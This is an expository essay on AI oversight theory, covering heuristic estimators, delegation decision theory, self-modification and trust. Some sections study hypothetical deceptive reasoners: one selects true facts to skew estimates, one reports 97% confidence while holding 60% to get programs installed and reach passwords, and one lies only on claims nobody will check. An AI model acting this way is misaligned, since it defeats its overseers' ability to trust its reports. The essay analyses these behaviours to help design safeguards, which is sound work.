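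Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, follows a calculation step by step and tracks averages, covariances (which measure how two quantities vary together) and similar relations among larger groups. It treats any relation it hasn't tracked as zero.

Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and X and Z each have a covariance of 0.9 with Y. If the method hasn't tracked the covariance of X and Z, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't have a negative average. The error comes from treating X and Z as uncorrelated when both are strongly correlated with Y.

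### The sum of twenty digits

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, use a simple example to show how an estimator should respond to arguments. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90.

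The reasoner now proves that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. The estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After the reasoner has proved seven digits, the estimate has fallen to 77.5, because three of the seven are 0. When the reasoner has proved all twenty, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

### Errors that an estimator should not be able to predict

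The 2024 paper calls this requirement on estimators the principle of unpredictable errors. It resembles the martingale property, with arguments in place of evidence.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The first formal version of the principle, iterated estimation, requires that for every smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The left side is the estimator's estimate, given only Π′, of what it would estimate given all of Π. This should equal its current estimate of the quantity itself. For instance, with no arguments, it should estimate that its answer after the proof about √101 will be 90, even though running it with that proof would give 90.5.

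An estimator can satisfy this and still overreact. Suppose that on learning that the first digit is d, it moves its estimate twice as far as it should, to 90 + 2(d − 4.5). It then estimates 99 instead of 94.5 when d is 9, and 81 instead of 85.5 when d is 0. These errors cancel out over the ten possible digits, so the estimator can still correctly expect its estimate to be 90 on average. But the error is predictable from the digit, since the estimate is too high when d is 5 or more and too low when d is 4 or less.

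The second version, error orthogonality, excludes this. For all quantities X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The estimator should expect the error in the estimate of Y, multiplied by the estimate of some other quantity X, to average zero. If X is the first digit, the overreacting estimator's average is −8.25. Whenever the average isn't zero, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

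### Passing by special case

Both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so iterated estimation is easy to fake. A designer could add a rule that answers any question of the form "what would you estimate for Y, given Π?" with the present estimate of Y. The estimator would then satisfy iterated estimation however bad its estimates were. A forecaster could pass a similar test by always claiming not to expect a change of mind.

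Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how the estimator handles questions in general. They compare the estimator to a proof checker that receives the statement "if the checker accepts this proof of A, then A". This statement is provable for any particular proof, because if the checker accepts the proof, the proof establishes A, and if it doesn't, a record of the run shows that the "if" part is false. (Löb's theorem limits only the general claim about all proofs of A.) The checker should still verify the argument for the statement using its ordinary rules, rather than a special rule for statements of that form.

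No one knows whether the trick would still work for an estimator that also had to add up its estimates correctly and respect proofs. The conditions don't help much with designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

### Comparing estimates with the right answers

To avoid questions about the estimator itself, the 2024 paper also considers how its estimates compare with the correct answers over a whole distribution of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a quantity X if

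E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E is the average over the distribution. If X is always 1, this means that the errors average zero. If X is 1 for programs built with a certain compiler and 0 for all others, it means that the errors average zero on the programs built with that compiler.

Suppose each problem is to find 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator ignores the first term and answers 3c₂, so its error is 2c₁.

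- The error averages zero, so the estimator is right on average.
- The error is also uncorrelated with the estimate, since 2c₁ · 3c₂ averages zero. Multiplying all the estimates by some constant therefore wouldn't improve them.
- But the estimator isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because 2c₁ · c₁ averages 2.

An estimator is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X can't reduce its average squared error. Here, adding 2c₁ would eliminate the error.

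### Why combining arguments is hard

When the reasoner gives two arguments that suggest different estimates, the combined estimate should be accurate with respect to both. Linear regression, the standard statistical method for weighting several predictors, achieves this, but it requires knowing how strongly the two estimates are correlated.

Christiano and colleagues studied the average product of several jointly normal variables, a multidimensional version of the bell curve. If each variable has mean zero, the answer is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. For four variables it is

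s₁₂s₃₄ + s₁₃s₂₄ + s₁₄s₂₃,

where s₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second variables, and so on. Twenty variables have about 650 million pairings, and forty have more than 10²³. An argument in this setting adds up the terms for some of the pairings and ignores the rest.

Suppose the covariances are independent draws from a bell curve, and two arguments cover 100 pairings each. If the arguments share no pairings, the best weighted combination adds their totals. If they share 50, it gives each total a weight of 2/3, and if they share all 100, it averages the totals. The estimator therefore needs the number of shared pairings as an input, much as an overseer who hears from two reasoners needs to know how much of their evidence is the same.

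Counting the shared pairings is #P-hard when short descriptions specify enormous sets of them. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, such as counting the ways to set a formula's variables to true or false that make the formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The proof turns a formula into two arguments. The pairings in one represent the ways to set the variables, and those in the other represent the ways to satisfy each part of the formula, so the shared pairings are the solutions.

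The theorem covers only weighted sums of the two estimates, but the paper conjectures that no other fast method of combining them is accurate either. Sampling can estimate the overlap and achieve approximate accuracy, but the paper's method becomes extremely slow when the two arguments almost coincide.

The second case study is about estimating the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Each way of picking one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If no number in the grid is negative, the permanent can't be negative. The paper combines three rough estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. Combining them by regression is accurate, but it can give a negative answer for a grid of zeros with a single 1, whose permanent is 0. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by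 the grand-total estimate isn't accurate, but it avoids negative answers for grids without negative numbers, as long as the grand total isn't zero.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy can't replace the two conditions about self-prediction. Their main objection is that the choice of distribution over which to measure accuracy seems arbitrary. The overseer has the same difficulty with a single program, since an estimator could be right on average about all programs but wrong on average about programs by that program's author. They still think a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but they have not found a formal version that satisfies them.

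### Arguments chosen to mislead

A stronger reasoner might choose its arguments to move the estimate. A proof establishes a bound regardless of who supplies it, but a selection of true facts can make an estimate worse. In the example with twenty digits, nine digits are 5 or more. If the reasoner proved the values of only those nine, the estimate would rise from 90 to 109.5, although the right answer is 78. If it proved only the other eleven, the estimate would fall to 58.5.

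Asking a second reasoner to argue the other side doesn't always help, as Christiano and colleagues showed in 2022 with infinite sums. A finite version has 10,000 numbers, each with a 1/3 chance of being 2 and a 2/3 chance of being −1. The total is usually within 300 of zero. If each side may reveal 1,000 numbers, one reveals only 2s and the other only −1s, and the estimate is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000. The estimate favors the side arguing for a high total because each 2 moves it twice as far as each −1.

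To correct for this, the overseer would have to consider how the reasoner chose its arguments, which an estimator given only the arguments can't do. The 2024 paper discusses Jacob Hilton's proposal to penalize an argument for each calculation it contains. This would favor short explanations over long lists of convenient facts, but a selective argument could still mislead the estimator. The 2022 paper expresses the hope that the problem affects only certain badly behaved quantities.

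### Whether an estimator could trust itself

Suppose the reasoner shows that there is an argument that X is large which would convince the estimator, but doesn't present the argument itself. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate of X right away. The 2022 paper suggests that a rule allowing this might avoid Löb's theorem. The estimator would treat the existence of a convincing argument as a reason to believe the conclusion, which other reasons could outweigh. It wouldn't have to give a high probability to the statement "if a convincing argument that X is large exists, then X is large", which is the kind of statement that Löb's argument requires.

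Such an estimator might even conclude that ZFC set theory is consistent. Like Peano arithmetic, ZFC proves that it can prove each finite set of its axioms consistent but, if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Because these proofs exist, the estimator could accept that each finite set is consistent, and then infer that all the axioms together are almost certainly consistent.

This remains a conjecture because no suitable estimator exists to test it on. Christiano and colleagues call this part of their paper speculative and advise most readers to skip it. Misleading arguments also make the rule risky. In the digits example, convincing arguments exist both for a total above 109 and for one below 59, so learning that one of them exists should hardly change the estimate.

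### Competing with random sampling

Multiplying probabilities is already used in practice. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method that breaks an AI agent's claim into smaller ones and multiplies their probabilities. It warns that the method can count the same uncertainty twice when claims overlap. Five claims at 99% multiply to 95.1%, just too low for the overseer to install the program at the earlier payoffs. But if all five depend on the same fact, so that they are either all true or all false, the probability that they are all true is 99%.

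According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC began working on a more concrete goal in 2025, estimating the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling does. Sampling runs a network on many random inputs and averages the results, so it has trouble with rare failures. If one input in a billion causes a failure, it takes about a billion runs to see one.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) improved cumulant propagation and used it to calculate the average output of simple networks with random weights from the weights alone, without running any inputs through the networks. For networks with a fixed number of layers, they proved that the method reaches a sufficiently small error faster than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers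 of 256 units, it outperformed sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. When the method was used to estimate the probability of rare events, its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

This method succeeded without having to solve the hardest parts of the original problem. It follows a fixed procedure, so it doesn't have to combine arguments from an untrusted reasoner, and researchers can measure its errors by comparing its answers with very large samples. Wu and colleagues leave open how to extend it to trained networks and networks designed to defeat it. ARC has started a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

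Even a perfect estimate of how often random inputs cause memory errors might not be enough for the overseer, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

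## From accepting beliefs to handing over decisions

Until now the overseer has used the reasoner's confidence to decide which programs to install. With thousands of programs a day, the overseer may prefer to let the reasoner install them itself. The overseer then no longer sees the reasoner's confidence in each program before the reasoner installs it, and the reasoner's goals and other capabilities start to matter.

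Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, describe this choice with three factors: how accurate the reasoner's beliefs are, how closely its values match the overseer's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it can access. They assume that each party always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own standards. Real AI systems may not always do so, but Herrmann and colleagues expect that to make delegation harder to justify.

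### Handing over every decision

When the two parties share the same values and face the same decisions, the overseer should be willing to hand over every decision if and only if it totally trusts the reasoner. Herrmann and colleagues then let the values differ, and the overseer may be unsure of both the reasoner's beliefs and its values. A profile is one possible combination of these beliefs and values.

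Their theorem says that the overseer is willing to delegate every decision exactly when the following holds for every possible profile and every pair of options. If the overseer would strictly prefer the first option on learning the reasoner's profile, then a reasoner with that profile strictly prefers it too. The theorem covers finitely many possible worlds and has four further assumptions:

- The reasoner is certain of its own beliefs and values.
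- Options can be spliced. For any two options and any event, a third option gives the result of the first if the event happens and the result of the second if it doesn't.
- Some option is certain to give one result, and another is certain to give a result that the overseer likes less.
- If the reasoner is indifferent between two options, the overseer can't rule out that it will choose either one.

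The proof shows how a single disagreement rules out delegating every decision. Suppose the overseer, on learning that the reasoner has a certain profile, would want to reject a program that such a reasoner would install. We can use splicing to build a decision in which "install" and "reject" have their usual results if the reasoner has this profile, and the choice makes no difference otherwise. A reasoner with the profile is certain of having it, so it chooses "install". The overseer would do better by always choosing "reject", and so should not delegate this decision.

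The theorem also implies that if the reasoner considers one event more likely than another, the overseer, on learning the profile, must consider the first at least as likely as the second. An overconfident reasoner might still choose well in a single decision because it is also unusually cautious, but its caution can't make up for its overconfidence across all decisions.

The first assumption excludes the modest experts for whom Dorst and colleagues designed Total Trust, so the theorem doesn't cover a reasoner that is unsure of its own beliefs. The condition is also all-or-nothing. With the earlier payoffs, the overseer wants a program installed if it is more than 95.24% likely to be safe. If the reasoner gains an extra 0.01 from every installation, it will install anything above 95.19%. This small difference is enough to fail the condition, even though it reduces the overseer's expected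 payoff by at most 0.01 per program.

### Handing over one kind of decision

Delegating only some decisions requires much less agreement. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with the underconfident forecaster from the discussion of Total Trust. It gives rain a probability of 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one. The overseer's credence in rain is 0.5. Someone will offer the overseer a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price the overseer doesn't know yet. The table gives the overseer's expected gain at three possible prices.

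| Price of the bet | Overseer decides alone | Forecaster decides | Overseer decides after hearing the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

At every price, letting the forecaster decide is at least as good for the overseer as deciding alone, so the overseer can delegate before knowing the price. But the overseer would disagree with some of the forecaster's choices. At a price of 0.90, the forecaster declines the bet after forecasting 0.6, even though rain is then certain. At 0.30, it accepts the bet after forecasting 0.4, even though the bet is then sure to lose.

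This doesn't contradict the theorem, because bets that depend only on rain can't include conditions about the forecaster. Suppose someone offered the bet at 0.90 but it applied only after a forecast of 0.6. The overseer would gain 0.05 on average by accepting, but the forecaster would decline.

The forecaster and the overseer want the same thing, so this example is only about beliefs. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, an adviser has better information but different values. A box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and whoever decides may open it or leave it. An overseer who decides alone opens the box and gains 2 on average. The adviser first learns one amount that isn't in the box. With the overseer's values, it would earn the overseer 2.33 on average. But half the time the adviser gets an extra 4 from opening the box, and half the time opening it costs the adviser 3.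 The overseer's average then falls to 1.92, so delegating is slightly worse than deciding alone. (The paper's own scores for this example contain slips, but its verdict is the same.)

### Scoring a set of decisions, and the effect of reach

An overseer usually has to delegate before knowing which decisions will come up, so it must average over the likely ones. Herrmann and colleagues do this for gambles that one can accept or decline, where declining gives 0. They adapt Konek's measure, which penalizes accepting losing bets and declining winning ones, by setting the penalty for each mistake to the amount lost or missed. If both parties would face the same gambles, the overseer should delegate when the reasoner's expected penalty is no higher than its own. This gives the same answer as comparing average payoffs.

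A reasoner with more options than the overseer may face different gambles. Suppose the overseer can open three boxes, each with three equally likely amounts. The first holds −6, 3 or 9, the second −8, −4 or 12, and the third −10, 2 or 3. The best policy is to open the first and leave the third; opening the second makes no difference on average. The overseer then gains an average of 0.67 per box. The reasoner has the same beliefs and values but can also open two more boxes, one worth 2.5 on average and the other always worth 5. It averages 1.9 per box across all five, so the overseer should delegate, even for a fee of 1.

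Wider reach can also leave the overseer much worse off. Suppose the reasoner gets a private benefit of 5 from every box it opens, so it opens them all. With only the first three boxes, the overseer still gains 0.11 per box on average. If the reasoner can also open two boxes that always lose 4, the overseer loses an average of 1.53 per box. Similarly, a reasoner allowed to install programs might be able to read passwords or manipulate the staff who supervise it, so the overseer should consider what else that permission makes possible.

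When the gambles differ, Herrmann and colleagues use a score equal to the expected cost of mistakes minus the expected gain from accepting winning gambles, so a lower score is better. The score favors delegation in the five-box example, but it can mislead because it penalizes missed gains, even though they leave the overseer no poorer.

One of the paper's examples has this problem. A box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. An overseer who decides alone never opens it and gets $0. An adviser who learns one amount that isn't in the box, and has a different attitude to risk, would earn the overseer about $23 on average before a $50 fee. The paper recommends delegating, but the overseer would lose about $27 per box, or about $2 if the fee applied only to boxes the adviser opened. Comparing average payoffs directly is safer, and it shows that delegating would be worthwhile at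 a flat fee of $20, despite the different attitudes to risk.

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that an overseer who faces similar decisions many times could learn by trial and error when to delegate. They note that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

### Trust as having no wish to modify

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on which modifications are possible. An overseer that can only shut the reasoner down or leave it running may leave it running, and so count as trusting it, even if the overseer wants an improvement that nobody knows how to make.

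It may also be hard to tell whether a modification is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) attributes part of this difficulty to self-reference. It argues that better measures of success can't remove the difficulty, and that one has to limit how much computation the evaluation uses and how many proposals it considers.

Demski and colleagues prove theorems about an agent that can modify its own later choices. This agent reasons with probabilities, unlike the proof-based agent that could not approve its successor, but the question is again whether it can leave its later choices alone.

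An agent can want to modify itself even if it expects to reason well. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so most agents would refuse. An agent that foresees this would like to change its later self before the toss.

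Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does what it would earlier have wanted to commit to doing in its present situation. It therefore judges its actions by its original probabilities, without updating them on what it has since observed. It pays the $10 and doesn't need to modify itself beforehand.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on its outward behavior. But we can learn little about trust from this proof, because the agent has no choices left to make later.

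Their third theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time and may not know what it will choose later. It states that this agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies its later choices to the best action that doesn't. The theorem has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each modification fixes the agent's choice in exactly one other situation, and can't force it to make a further modification.
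- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: forcing a later choice is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly and then making that choice anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent values "whichever later choice is part of the best pair of present and later choices" at least as highly as that best pair.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later choice that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair.
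- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow updateless decision theory, though it need not know which action this will lead to.

The proof starts with any modification that forces a later choice. By fairness, such a modification is worth no more than some pair of a present action and a later choice, and so no more than the best pair. By the faith assumption, the agent can replace the later choice in that pair with "whichever choice is best" without lowering its estimate. By the last two assumptions, this is what the agent will do anyway, so the modification gains nothing.

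### Valuing a choice before knowing what it is

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that makes some quantity largest. Suppose the agent will choose between two programs tomorrow. Given its best action today, it expects a gain of 0.37 from installing the first and 0.10 from installing the second, but it doesn't yet know which one its later calculation will select. Faith in Joint Argmax requires it to expect at least 0.37 from "whichever I find best". If it expects only 0.30, perhaps because it thinks it might make a mistake, it will prefer to modify itself so that it has to install the first program, which looks better by 0.07.

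Demski and colleagues admit that this assumption is rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle because the agent, though allowed to be ignorant of its later actions, must estimate their value as well as if it knew them.

The agent can also satisfy the assumption by overestimating its later choices. If it is certain that it will always choose well, it won't want to modify itself, even if it actually chooses badly. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent won't modify its own judgment, but the overseer still has to find out whether that judgment is good.

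A small failure of the assumption does limited damage. *Tiling Without Omniscience* points out that if the agent undervalues its later best choice by at most ε, no modification can look better than the alternatives by more than ε. This follows from the proof, which uses the assumption only once. But an agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate would still modify itself for a tiny gain, unless the modification carried a penalty of at least ε.

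Demski has since relaxed another part of the model. The 2025 theorems treat self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. A follow-up paper, "Communication & Trust", instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, according to *understanding trust project update*. Demski describes it as an incremental improvement.

Extending such results to a human overseer and an AI system raises another difficulty. Updateless decision theory needs a prior, the agent's original set of probabilities. Demski's essay *coherent care* acknowledges that assuming one seems to be a drawback when the two parties may not even describe the world with the same concepts. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a newer project that returns to agents that do update. It represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and AI progress with another,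 to study when one should trust the other.

### When the reasoner does not report what it believes

All of these conditions are about what the reasoner believes, but an overseer usually has only what it reports. Suppose the reasoner is 60% confident that a program is safe but reports 97% because it wants the program installed, perhaps to gain access to the passwords the program collects. Its actual credences could still satisfy probabilistic reflection, the self-trust of a logical inductor and the martingale property. The overseer could even be right to defer to those credences under Reflection or Total Trust. None of these standards rules out the lie, because none requires the reasoner to report its credences truthfully.

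Checking the reported figures doesn't rule this out either, because a reasoner that raises some of them can adjust its answers to related questions to keep them all consistent.

The overseer can allow for the possibility of a lie. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a person who gives some weight to the stated meaning of a message and the rest to other explanations of why the sender sent it. Suppose 60% of programs are safe. An honest reasoner would report 97% for half of all programs, and 97% of those would be safe. A dishonest one would report 97% for every program. If the overseer is initially 90% confident that the reasoner is honest, a report of 97% should lead to a credence in safety of

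(0.9 × 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.903.

This is too low for the overseer to install the program. The report raises the chance that the reasoner is dishonest from 10% to 18%, because a dishonest reasoner reports 97% twice as often. To install the program based on the report, the overseer would have to start out at least 97.6% confident that the reasoner is honest.

If the reasoner's aims have nothing to do with the overseer's interests, what it says may be useless to the overseer. *Robust Communication* (2025) starts from the result that a sender whose preferences are unrelated to the receiver's can't persuade the receiver at all if the receiver is even slightly unsure what the sender wants. An overseer who believed that the reasoner wanted programs installed whether or not they were safe would have little reason to respond to its figures. A formal proof would still help,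 because the proof checker does not depend on the reasoner's honesty.

A proper scoring rule encourages honest reports only if the reasoner cares enough about its score. Under the squared-error rule, a reasoner that is 60% confident the program is safe but reports 97% raises its expected penalty from 0.24 to about 0.38. If it values getting the program installed more than this difference of about 0.14, it does better by lying. The overseer could make the penalty larger, but can apply it only after someone finds out whether the program is safe. A reasoner that knew which claims nobody would ever settle could lie about only those and build an excellent record by reporting honestly on the rest.
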